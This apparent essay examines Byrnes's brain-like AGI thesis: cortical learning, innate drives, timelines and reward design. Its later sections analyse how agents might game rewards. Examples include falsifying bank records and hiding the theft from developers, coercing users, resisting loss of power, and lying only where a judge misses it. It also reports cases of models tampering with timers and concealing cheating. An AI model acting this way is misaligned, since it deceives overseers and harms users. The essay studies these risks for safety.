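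A further objection is that brains have no moment of initialisation. An engineer sets a network's connections to random values and then starts training, but a brain grows, fires, adds synapses and prunes them all at once. The commenter asked whether initialisation happens when the first synapses form, at birth, or after college graduation. Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that someone might someday write to do the useful things the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a program that learns from scratch. The commenter agreed that it might, and that the content evolution has put into the cortex is probably not strictly necessary. But he thought Byrnes still needed to either show how the parts of the brain add up to a mind, or build an abstract system that does what a mind does and find its components in the brain.

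Scientists' opinions are hard to survey because few have addressed the question in these terms. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter because O'Reilly has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models the mind as a set of probabilistic programs. He also lists a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, which discusses learning and innateness without distinguishing the cortex from the brainstem. These classifications are Byrnes's own, and omitting the distinction is weaker evidence of disagreement than rejecting it.

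His confidence comes mostly from years of trying to explain one fact about psychology after another on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. He keeps finding explanations that he considers elegant, and he thinks he would have quickly gotten stuck if the assumption were false. It's hard for anyone else to put much weight on this experience, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

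### When theory got there first

There is at least one famous case of a learning rule that theorists wrote down before neuroscientists found it in the brain. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a learner updates its predictions as soon as its expectations change, without waiting for the final outcome. Its prediction error is

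δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received at this moment, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The lever-pressing rat's error was just reward minus expectation, and the middle term is what's new.

For example, a monkey might see a light and then get a drop of juice worth 1, with γ equal to 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned that the light means juice, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the monkey's expectation rises from 0 to 1 before any reward arrives. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

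Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they first fired at the juice, later fired at the signal that predicted it, and paused when expected juice failed to come. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski connected the recordings to the theory in 1996, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague summarized the case in a short paper the following year. By then Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used the rule to train a strong backgammon program. He did not need the dopamine findings to do this, and none of this work required knowing why monkeys like juice.

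The case supports the worry, but the work was less purely theoretical than it sounds. Sutton and Barto drew early on behavioural data from decades of psychologists' conditioning experiments on animals. Their theory also predicted a single number, which made it easy to recognise in a recording. Nobody has found an equally simple signature of learning in the cortex. Even the match with dopamine is disputed. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release tracks what causes a reward rather than errors in predicting it.

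Backpropagation is a less encouraging case, because it transformed engineering but still hasn't explained the cortex after 40 years. The method passes errors backwards through a network to adjust every layer. It became popular in 1986 and now trains nearly all large AI systems. Neurons can't carry it out in its standard form, because the errors would have to travel back through connections that match the forward ones in strength. Theorists have devised many substitutes that neurons could use, but neuroscientists have not agreed on any of them.

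### How long it might take

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and says that nobody knows how it works. Dozens of conflicting theories try to explain what the layers do, and some come with toy simulations that have no practical use. Marblestone largely agrees. The cortex might do something like backpropagation, or use a quite different method that lets each area predict any part of its input from any other part.

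Decades of failure to reverse-engineer cortical learning could mean that the problem needs data no one has collected. Byrnes prefers to think that the answer is fairly simple but hard to find, like some mathematical proofs. He also gives the example of wheeled suitcases, which engineers could have built long before anyone did.

A crude rule estimates that a problem unsolved for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of being solved in the next t years. Mountcastle proposed his common cortical algorithm about 50 years ago, so the chance of an answer is 5/55, or 9 percent, within 5 years and 25/75, or 33 percent, within 25 years. The rule ignores everything particular about the problem, including growth in computing power and in the number of people working on it. Still, given these odds, someone who expects an answer within 25 years needs a reason to think progress will be faster than before.

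Byrnes expects cortical learning to be understood first, though without much confidence. In both June 2025 and January 2026, he estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away. He thinks building and training such a system would take only a couple of years once its designers had the algorithm. If the rest of the steering subsystem caused no delay, they would have to understand cortical learning by sometime between about 2029 and 2049.

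He says he doesn't know whether people will understand the cortex, striatum and cerebellum well enough within 20 years. He thinks it might take 5 years or 100. He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, but he can't infer much from that about how long people will take to stumble on it. He is more confident that his opponents are wrong to rule out success within 20 years.

### What AI research agents change

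AI agents that do research could widen the gap between progress on cortical learning and progress on innate drives. They can write and test learning algorithms in software around the clock, but to study a social drive they would have to wait for mice to grow up and interact. This is an inference from how people do the two kinds of work, not a measured effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thinking, programming and simulation make up 80 percent of the work on A but only 30 percent of the work on B, and that animal experiments make up the rest. If agents do the first kind of work ten times as fast but don't speed up the experiments, A takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time and B takes 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73, so A goes about 3.6 times as fast and B about 1.4 times. The gap depends heavily on A's 80 percent share. If Marblestone is right that A also needs a lot of new data, and only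 half of the work on A is of the kind that agents speed up, A goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Byrnes does not expect language models to find the new algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares them to other useful research tools, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. He gave his reasons in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, an early 2026 conversation with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. People spent thousands of years inventing concepts and building further concepts on them. Byrnes thinks that a language model can work with a new idea while it is in the text in front of the model, but cannot absorb it well enough to spend months building on it. If the model trained on its own conclusions, it would also absorb its mistakes and eventually get worse.

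Shapira wasn't convinced. He said that agents could already do in half an hour what used to take him a weekend, and suggested that a second process could take notes on an agent's work and retrain it every few days. Byrnes admitted that he would not have predicted what language models can do, and said that he hadn't yet installed a coding agent. His comparison with PyTorch is less convincing now that language models do a good deal of research themselves. His narrower doubt is harder to dismiss. An agent can try thousands of variations on a learning rule if each can be scored automatically, but the cortical algorithm may belong to a family that nobody has thought to search.

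Agents could also help with B. Language models can speed up the kind of synthesis behind Byrnes's sketches of social drives, analyse recordings, and suggest the next experiment. But they can't find out from a simulation whether a sketch is true of mice, so they may produce plausible theories of drives much faster than laboratories can test them.

### Signs to watch for

Commercial products would be a very late sign that cortical learning had been understood. Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent, and that going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent will take at most two years. This is partly because neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which engineers could use quickly once they understood the outline. Those times may be far too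 short, but the place to look for earlier signs is still small research models, including ones whose makers advertise robustness or adaptability and never mention general intelligence.

Several developments there would suggest that researchers are close to answering question A:

- Theorists who now disagree about what the six layers do settle on one or two accounts, and one of these correctly predicts recordings from cortical areas that played no part in its construction.
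- A model based on cortical circuits stops being a toy. It might match ordinary machine learning on a practical task with much less training data, or learn to see, hear and move with only its settings and inputs changed.
- A group of learners that start from random connections and never encounter grammatical language invent one. Deaf children in Nicaragua did this when they created a new sign language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text could do it.

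Researchers would show progress on question B by writing down part of a mouse's reward function and using it to predict what the mouse will work for, or avoid, in a social situation no one has tested. If they keep finding circuits but make no such predictions, while cortical models keep improving, the discoveries would be arriving in the order Byrnes fears.

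## Finding the least innate equipment a cortical learner needs

The worry applies only if a cortical learner can become capable with little innate equipment, such as curiosity and a rough attraction to faces. If it needs most of what the hypothalamus and brainstem provide, its builder has to wait for the same slow experiments that would reveal the social drives.

Children and machines may need different amounts of innate equipment. A child has to become competent within a few years, using the experience one body can collect. A machine can practise for the equivalent of a thousand childhoods, and its builders can choose what it sees. So evidence that infants rely on an innate signal doesn't show that a machine would need it.

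### Curiosity

A learner that gets a reward only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before the game awards any points. DeepMind's 2015 program, which learned dozens of other Atari games, scored zero.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues added a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Their method uses two networks that both receive the current screen. One has random connections that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output:

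curiosity reward = (learner's output − fixed network's output)²

Suppose the fixed network outputs 0.8 for a certain room. On the first visit the learner outputs 0.3, so the reward is 0.25. After some practice it outputs 0.7 and the reward falls to 0.01, so the program can get more reward by going elsewhere. The program averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 2,500 for the same program without the curiosity reward and 4,700 for an average human.

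Later programs did better. Go-Explore, from Uber in 2019, kept a list of places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points without rewarding prediction errors. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) learned how much weight to give curiosity at different times and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set. Engineers developed all of these methods without knowing how curiosity works in animals, so they can build this part of the scaffolding before neuroscientists explain it.

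Curiosity also needs direction. Burda and colleagues tested a related method that rewards an agent for errors in predicting the next image. They put the agent in a maze with a television on the wall. The agent could bring up an unpredictable picture every time it changed the channel, and it made much slower progress through the maze. Byrnes similarly worries that a learner could become absorbed in the shapes of clouds.

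A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity belongs to the steering subsystem, since it might come from how the cortex is organised. Byrnes answered that learning to predict is different from wanting to predict well. An animal that wanted only to predict well could sit in a dark room all day, and few animals do. He thinks signals from the cortex feed into the calculation of reward, but concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary which subsystem the connection is assigned to. If the reader is right, though, a builder who copied the cortical algorithm would also get curiosity.

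### Faces and speech

An innate attraction to people could direct a learner's curiosity. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of 9 minutes, who had not yet seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions or a blank.

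Few psychologists took notice, partly because one-month-olds showed no such preference. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a replication with 24 newborns whose average age was 37 minutes. An experimenter who did not know which picture she was holding moved it slowly along a large protractor. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Adding scrambled features to the blank increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face added only 8 more.

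In tests that timed how long babies looked at a screen, five-week-olds had no preference and ten-week-olds preferred the face. Morton and Johnson explain this with two mechanisms. A crude innate detector, probably below the cortex, turns the newborn towards faces. A second system learns what faces look like and, at about two months, starts to control where the baby looks. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues found in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* that the newborn's tracking of faces fades during the second month. This fits Byrnes's expectation that some innate signals matter only at the start.

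The detector can be crude, as research on chicks shows. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) reports that a chick without a mother will become attached to almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, such as a red box or a blue ball. But given a choice, chicks raised in the dark turn towards anything with the features of a head and neck in the right arrangement, even if it belongs to another species of bird. In a farmyard the nearest such object is the mother hen, so a rough preference is enough to give the learning system the right examples.

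The human detector may be even cruder. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a rival explanation, in which newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, perhaps because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, infants no longer prefer top-heavy shapes by three months but still prefer faces. Which account is right matters less to a builder than to psychologists, because the rival account would only mean that the detector takes even less code.

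An attraction to faces also differs from a wish for company. *Face detection mechanisms* lists newly hatched tortoises, which get no parental care, among the animals that prefer face-like patterns without having seen a face.

*An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes that evolution gave humans a bias in what they notice, but no special machinery for grammar. In this account, infants treat speech directed at them, with its eye contact and exaggerated rhythm, as especially reliable evidence, and the same bias draws their own sounds towards what they hear. Reynolds compares this to blind people who become very skilled at navigating by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, without having evolved to do so.

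Reynolds's account is a proposal that comes with tests, including one on newborns. Tests on newborns will have to account for the months of listening before birth. PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech study finds* notes that a fetus can hear language from about the twentieth to twenty-fourth week of pregnancy, so a newborn's preference for speech may be partly learned. Builders could give a learner this preference without knowing how much of it is innate in babies. Byrnes points out that a drive to attend to language needs only a classifier that tells speech from other sounds with reasonable accuracy, which he calls trivial with today's tools.

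### Practice data and separate training signals

Retinal waves give the visual cortex something to learn from before the eyes open. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), Ligeralde and colleagues tested whether they also help an artificial network. They first trained an image network only on recordings and simulations of retinal waves. The network then became considerably better at recognising an object that had moved to another part of the picture, but only slightly better at classifying images in general. A mouse benefits from retinal waves because it has no other visual input yet, but a machine can watch real video from the start, so the waves are probably among the easiest items to leave out.

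The brain also sends different training signals to different places. Asterisk cites the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each connected to its own compartment of the centre where the fly learns associations. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the remembered song of an older bird. When a young bird practises alone, this signal marks its mistakes, but the same circuits suppress the signal when the bird sings to a mate.

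Engineers have long trained different parts of one network on different errors, so separate signals need not be an obstacle. A builder would still need to know which signal should go to which area. If the learner works only with something close to the brain's own arrangement, finding this out could take a lot of anatomical research, although that research would concern wiring and not the causes of guilt or sympathy.

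Byrnes concludes from candidates like these that a minimal steering subsystem may be easy to build. It might not take years, and a competent researcher might succeed after a couple of tries. He adds that it might be very hard, and that the list may be missing something. His optimism seems justified for each known item but less so for the whole list. If a learner stayed stupid, its builder could not easily tell whether it lacked an innate signal or had the wrong learning algorithm.

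### Concepts from a simple cue

A small amount of innate equipment can lead to concepts that were not built in. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) asked how infants learn to recognise hands, which change shape constantly and were too hard for the computer vision of the time. They gave their model an innate detector for "movers", patches of the image that move up to something stationary and make it move. When people handle objects, the mover is usually a hand, so the model collected examples of hands from unlabelled video and learned to recognise hands even when they were not moving anything.

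It used the same events to learn where people are looking. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so each time a hand made contact, the model stored a picture of the face and the direction from the face to the hand. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the model came close to adult accuracy on new faces. The model started with a face detector, so its only innate equipment for hands and gaze was that detector and one motion cue. Being able to follow another person's gaze helps an infant learn words and imitate adults.

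Researchers have also trained models on what infants see and hear. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, with transcripts of what people said nearby. Their network learned to match images with the accompanying words. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the matching picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. According to the paper, models can learn links between words and objects from such material, but it is still unclear how robust and general this learning is.

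These networks had no drive to look at faces or hands, but the children wearing the cameras did, and the children determined where the cameras pointed. Their parents also talked about what the children were looking at. The experiments show that a fairly general algorithm can learn from input that a child's instincts have already selected. To find out whether it can learn without those instincts, the experimenters would have to let the learner aim its own camera.

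A child's body partly determines what the child sees. In *Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Saber Sheybani and colleagues found that networks learned best when training began with video from the youngest infants, whose view is slower and simpler because they can't yet get around. A builder can copy this by training on the youngest infants' videos first.

### The case that much more is innate

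Many psychologists would consider this list far too short. The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with core knowledge, separate systems for objects, agents, number, geometry and social partners. In a 1985 experiment, she, Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the hidden box, as if they expected the box to be solid.

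Five-month-olds have already had a long time to watch solid objects, though, while experiments on chicks can control experience from hatching. Pandey, Wood and Wood describe one in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). Chicks grew up in chambers where the only object was an image on a screen, and they later recognised it from unfamiliar angles. Transformers trained on simulated video from a chick's point of view in the same chambers could also do this. Innate knowledge of objects therefore seems unnecessary for recognising them. The experiment did not test whether the networks expected objects to be solid or agents to have goals.

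Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind has specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Usually fewer than 30 percent get it right when the rule is abstract. When the rule sets a requirement for a benefit, such as being old enough to drink beer, and the task is to catch cheats, 65 to 80 percent get it right. But most of the people tested were adults with years of practice at spotting cheats, so learning could also explain the difference.

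With Clark Barrett, they made the more relevant argument in 2005 that an innate motive needs some way to recognise what it is about. For example, evolution could not have given people an aversion to mating with siblings without also giving them a way to identify siblings. This is a good argument that the steering subsystem contains some knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge resembles an adult's concept. A crude cue, such as having lived together in early childhood, might be enough.

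Steven Pinker argues that children need innate equipment to learn language, because they acquire it from what seems to be too little evidence. Language models weaken his argument, because they learn grammar without innate grammatical rules. They usually need thousands of times more words than a child hears, but the 2023 BabyLM challenge limited entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. The best entries distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more than 80 percent of the time. Children are fluent long before adolescence, after hearing fewer words, and innate attention or innate grammar could explain the difference.

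Another popular idea is that evolution works like pretraining, so the genome stores a partly trained network that experience merely adjusts. Byrnes objects that the anatomy looks different. If evolution worked like pretraining, he would expect a single path that starts out useful and improves. But a fruit fly sends smells along two paths, one to a centre that learns and the other to a centre that produces innate responses. He found a report of a similar division in the worm *C. elegans*, though he says he is no expert on the worm. A division in smell does not rule out the possibility that the learning path itself starts out partly trained.

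Slides from CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, suggest a position in between, in which infants start with "proto-concepts" such as movers, which then guide learning towards concepts such as hands. This seems the most plausible view of infants, and it would require more scaffolding than curiosity and faces.

The worry remains even if Spelke is right. A machine that needed innate knowledge of solid objects would take longer to build, but a theorist could write that knowledge down or a network could learn it from video. Neither would reveal anything about sympathy. The discoveries would come in the right order only if capability depended on the social drives.

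### Whether social drives are scaffolding

Byrnes finds it very hard to believe that general intelligence requires typical human social drives. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who lost her amygdala to a rare disease. All have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. He even guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

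But none of these people lacked social drives altogether. Byrnes observes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He thinks everyone has much the same circuits set to different strengths, with some drives so weak they are effectively absent.

Timing also matters, because SM probably lost her amygdala in late childhood, after she had learned to talk. In a 2013 study, Warren Jones and Ami Klin followed infants from two months of age and found that those later diagnosed with autism looked at people's eyes normally at first, then looked less between two and six months. More than a third of autistic eight-year-olds in American surveys also have an intellectual disability. That doesn't mean weak social drives caused the disability, but choosing only capable people as examples hides the possibility.

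SM's case is also some evidence that innate attention matters. She could not recognise fear in photographs of faces. In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she was not looking at the eyes. When they told her to, she recognised fear as well as anyone. The instruction substituted for the missing signal, which shows that something simple can sometimes replace a complicated part of the brain. Her case provides little evidence about the hypothalamus, though, because Byrnes places the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

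The best argument on the other side comes from Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has long compared children with apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees both solved about 68 percent of the problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children scored 74 percent and the apes about half that. Tomasello concludes that human intelligence grows largely out of an early ability to learn from other people.

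Much of that learning happens in joint attention, when a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls joint attention necessary for a child's first words. Joint attention also seems to involve a social drive. In 2004 Ulf Liszkowski, Tomasello and colleagues found that one-year-olds pointed at interesting events more often when an adult looked back and forth between the event and the child and talked excitedly about the event than when the adult looked only at the event or only at the child. The infants evidently wanted to share their interest.

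A machine might learn from people without that motive. Vong's network learned some words with no notion of another mind, and Ullman and colleagues' model learned to follow gaze from a motion cue and a face detector. A builder could also reward a system for predicting what a person will look at or do next, which would make it attend closely to people without caring about them. So the scaffolding probably includes attention to people but not sympathy or guilt. The wish for approval is harder to classify, because it may keep a child imitating adults through years of practice. If a machine needed it, builders would have to understand at least one important social drive before they could build a capable system.

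### Removing one signal at a time

Experimenters can't raise a child without social drives, but they can raise a model without them. Reynolds proposes a test of this kind, a simulation of language learning that varies how strongly the learner favours speech directed at it. A broader version could go as follows:

1. Put a learner in a simulated home with objects and talking people, and let it control its own gaze and movement. Give it every candidate signal, including a rough version of the wish for approval.
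2. Train it again several times, leaving out a different signal each time. With six signals and five repeats, this takes 35 runs, including those with the full set. Testing every combination would take 320, which may be worthwhile because one signal can make up for the loss of another.
3. Replace each signal with a cruder one, such as a detector for top-heavy patterns instead of faces, and with a version that delivers the same amount of reward at random times. If the random version works just as well, what the signal detects doesn't matter.
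4. Switch each signal off partway through training to find out whether the learner needs it only at the start.
5. Test object recognition, gaze following, word learning and planning separately. Then give any learner that failed ten times as much experience, since an ability that appears late is only delayed.

Today such an experiment would have to use existing learning algorithms, which may need more or less help than the cortical algorithm does. The simulated people would also have to respond to the learner as parents do, or its wish for approval could not affect what it learns. Given those limits, the experiment would most weaken the worry if it showed that a learner without something like the wish for approval never gets beyond simple words and plans, however much experience it has and whatever its builders use instead.

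## Predicting the reward function builders would write without social drives

If a cortical learner can become capable without sympathy or guilt, its builders will have to decide what else to reward. Their likely choices are fairly easy to predict, because engineers already write reward functions and a few prominent researchers have published the ones they would use for a general AI.

### The likely defaults

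The simplest default is to reward an outcome that somebody wants. A programmer could give one point whenever a piece of software passes its tests, or could write

reward = bank balance now − bank balance an hour ago

Builders would probably add a curiosity reward to help the system learn when other rewards are rare. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes another common remedy, in which experts replace the rare reward with a more frequent one and adjust it by trial and error.

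Where success is hard to measure, a person can score the system's work. People are slow and expensive, so companies train a second network to predict their judgments. A common version gives each answer a score r and assumes that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit many real comparisons, and the score of a new answer then becomes its reward.

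Engineers often get rewards wrong even for narrow tasks. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from self-driving research published in leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. A reward function for running a company is unlikely to be better, since people agree less about what good management is than about what good driving is.

### The bank balance, step by step

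Byrnes's bank-balance reward works at first because honest work is the only way a weak system can raise the balance. Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop, and each week it can sell goods, take out a loan or alter the bank's records. A loan adds $20,000, with repayment due after the period that counts, and a failed application costs $100. Altering the records adds $1,000,000, and a failed attempt costs $10,000. For the two risky options,

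expected reward = chance of success × gain − chance of failure × cost

As the agent becomes more capable, its chance of getting a loan rises from 0 to 10 and then 90 percent, and its chance of altering the records rises from 0 to 0.1 and then 5 percent. With these invented numbers, the expected rewards are:

| Agent | Sell goods | Take out a loan | Alter the bank's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $50 | −$100 | −$10,000 |
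| Middling | $500 | $1,910 | −$8,990 |
| Strong | $5,000 | $17,990 | $40,500 |

The weak agent sells goods, and its developer sees a slowly rising balance. The middling agent applies for loans, although nine out of ten applications fail. The developer notices the debt, switches the agent off and changes the reward to the balance minus any debt. The next version goes back to selling goods. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", in which the developer trains the agent, watches it, and changes the reward or the training environment if it does the wrong thing.

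The repair doesn't protect the bank's records. Once the agent can earn $5,000 a week from sales, altering the records has a higher expected reward than selling if the chance of success exceeds about 1.5 percent. The reward function is the same above and below that threshold, so the developer can learn little from months of honest selling about what a more capable version will do.

The agent also profits from hiding the theft. Suppose it expects another $500,000 from future sales and would lose that money if the developer noticed the theft and shut it down. The developer has a 90 percent chance of noticing an open theft, but only a 10 percent chance if the agent disguises the money as customer payments, which make sales look excellent. The disguise is then worth 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000.

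A brain-like agent might not behave this way, because it would choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the reward function. After a year of selling goods, the agent might value selling for its own sake. Many people refuse an addictive drug that they would find rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Researchers call this mismatch goal misgeneralization. It might protect the bank, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect that errors in what an agent learns to value will cancel out errors in its reward.

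### Letting the user adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a more flexible reward. David Silver was a leading researcher on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and Richard Sutton co-invented temporal-difference learning. They argue that human ratings limit an agent, because raters won't reward a strategy whose merits they can't see. They prefer "grounded" rewards that measure what happens in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Their possible signals include profit, sales and income, so Byrnes's example of a bank balance is realistic. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, puts the company's first funding round at around $1 billion.

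They accept that one fixed signal would not produce a general-purpose assistant. In their sketch, a neural network chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might compute

reward = a × steps + b × hours of sleep − c × resting heart rate

The user reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts a, b and c. The agent learns to increase the reward while the network changes the reward function to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton think this would often let people correct a bad reward in time. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

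Byrnes replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but disagrees that this reward would make it safe. An agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing her to exercise. If her Spanish exam results determined its reward, it could bribe the examiner. Adjusting the weights won't help if every combination of signals rewards something terrible. Including the user's satisfaction won't help either, because a powerful agent could coerce her into reporting it. Byrnes admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it.

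The two sides are mostly imagining agents of different strengths. A user's complaints can correct an agent that is too weak to control the user, but Byrnes's agent is already strong enough to use threats. Silver and Sutton don't explain how a developer would recognise that an agent had become that strong. A developer could give the agent less reason to seek power by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, but would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

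### Hand-built costs

Yann LeCun's proposal, which he set out in a 2022 paper while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to human drives. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a fixed "intrinsic cost" module that computes the agent's immediate discomfort and a "critic" that learns to predict future discomfort. The agent plans actions that keep its total discomfort low. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that such costs are mathematically equivalent to rewards.

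LeCun's examples of discomfort include damage and low energy. He also suggests making an agent feel good when it explores, spends time with people, receives praise or sees that people nearby are happy. So at least one prominent researcher would include social drives. But he describes them in only a few phrases. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes tried to work out what the code for them would be.

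In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the scores, then freeze it and put it into the cost module. The robot could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

Byrnes worries that the robot might want to do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. The frozen network would have to score situations unlike any in its training, and the critic would have to predict those scores without having trained on such situations either. A planner that searches a huge range of possible futures for the lowest cost will tend to find the ones that these two components misjudge. The other costs add to the danger, because a robot penalized for running out of energy has a reason to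 stop people from controlling its power supply.

### Why nobody can write "be helpful"

A programmer who tries to avoid all this by giving one point for every helpful action still has to give the program a way to identify those actions. The system will have to learn the concept of helpfulness, so the programmer can't connect the reward to it in advance, just as the genome can't wire a drive to the concept of debt. The system's concept of helpfulness may also change as it learns.

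A builder could wait for the system to form a concept of helpfulness, find that concept with labelled examples and train the system to like it. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes considers this the start of a good plan, but he doesn't know how to finish it. Helping people usually pleases them, gives them what they asked for and leaves them better informed, but in unusual cases an action may do only some of these things. If someone believes in a false god, for example, it's unclear whether talking him out of it would be helpful. The labelled examples don't settle the question, and a system that can invent technologies will keep encountering choices that nobody has labelled.

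Alternatively, a language model could judge the system's behaviour against written rules. A commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) pointed out that companies already do this to train other language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that reward hacking will become a serious problem again because reward functions are written in code, not natural language. The commenter's example weakens that contrast, because code can call a language model.

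But the agent still gets its reward from the judge's verdict, so, as Byrnes puts it, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the agent gains 10 points from a lie and loses 50 if the judge catches it. Lying then increases its reward on average whenever the judge catches fewer than one lie in five, so the agent can learn to tell the lies that the judge misses.

*Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. It argues that almost all published rewards are behaviorist, but that human social drives are not. Curiosity is also an exception, because it depends on what the learner can already predict.

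### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, and it learned to score points by circling through the same targets without finishing the race.

Language-model agents have since found subtler tricks. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, had tampered with the timer. The same year, OpenAI researchers described a model that learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems and discussed the cheating in its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators were still reporting agents that tried to exploit tests or went beyond their authorised tasks.

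Two of these lessons probably apply to brain-like agents, because neither depends much on how the agent learned about the world. Rewards have gaps that their designers miss, and penalising visible signs of cheating can teach an agent to hide its cheating.

It's much less clear how often a brain-like agent would cheat, because this evidence comes from language models, which start out with habits from human text. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage safety research. This effect fell sharply when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The effect apparently depended on what cheating means in human writing, so a brain-like agent might not show it. But such an agent would also lack whatever restraint language models get from human text.

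### Whether a cortex has dangerous goals

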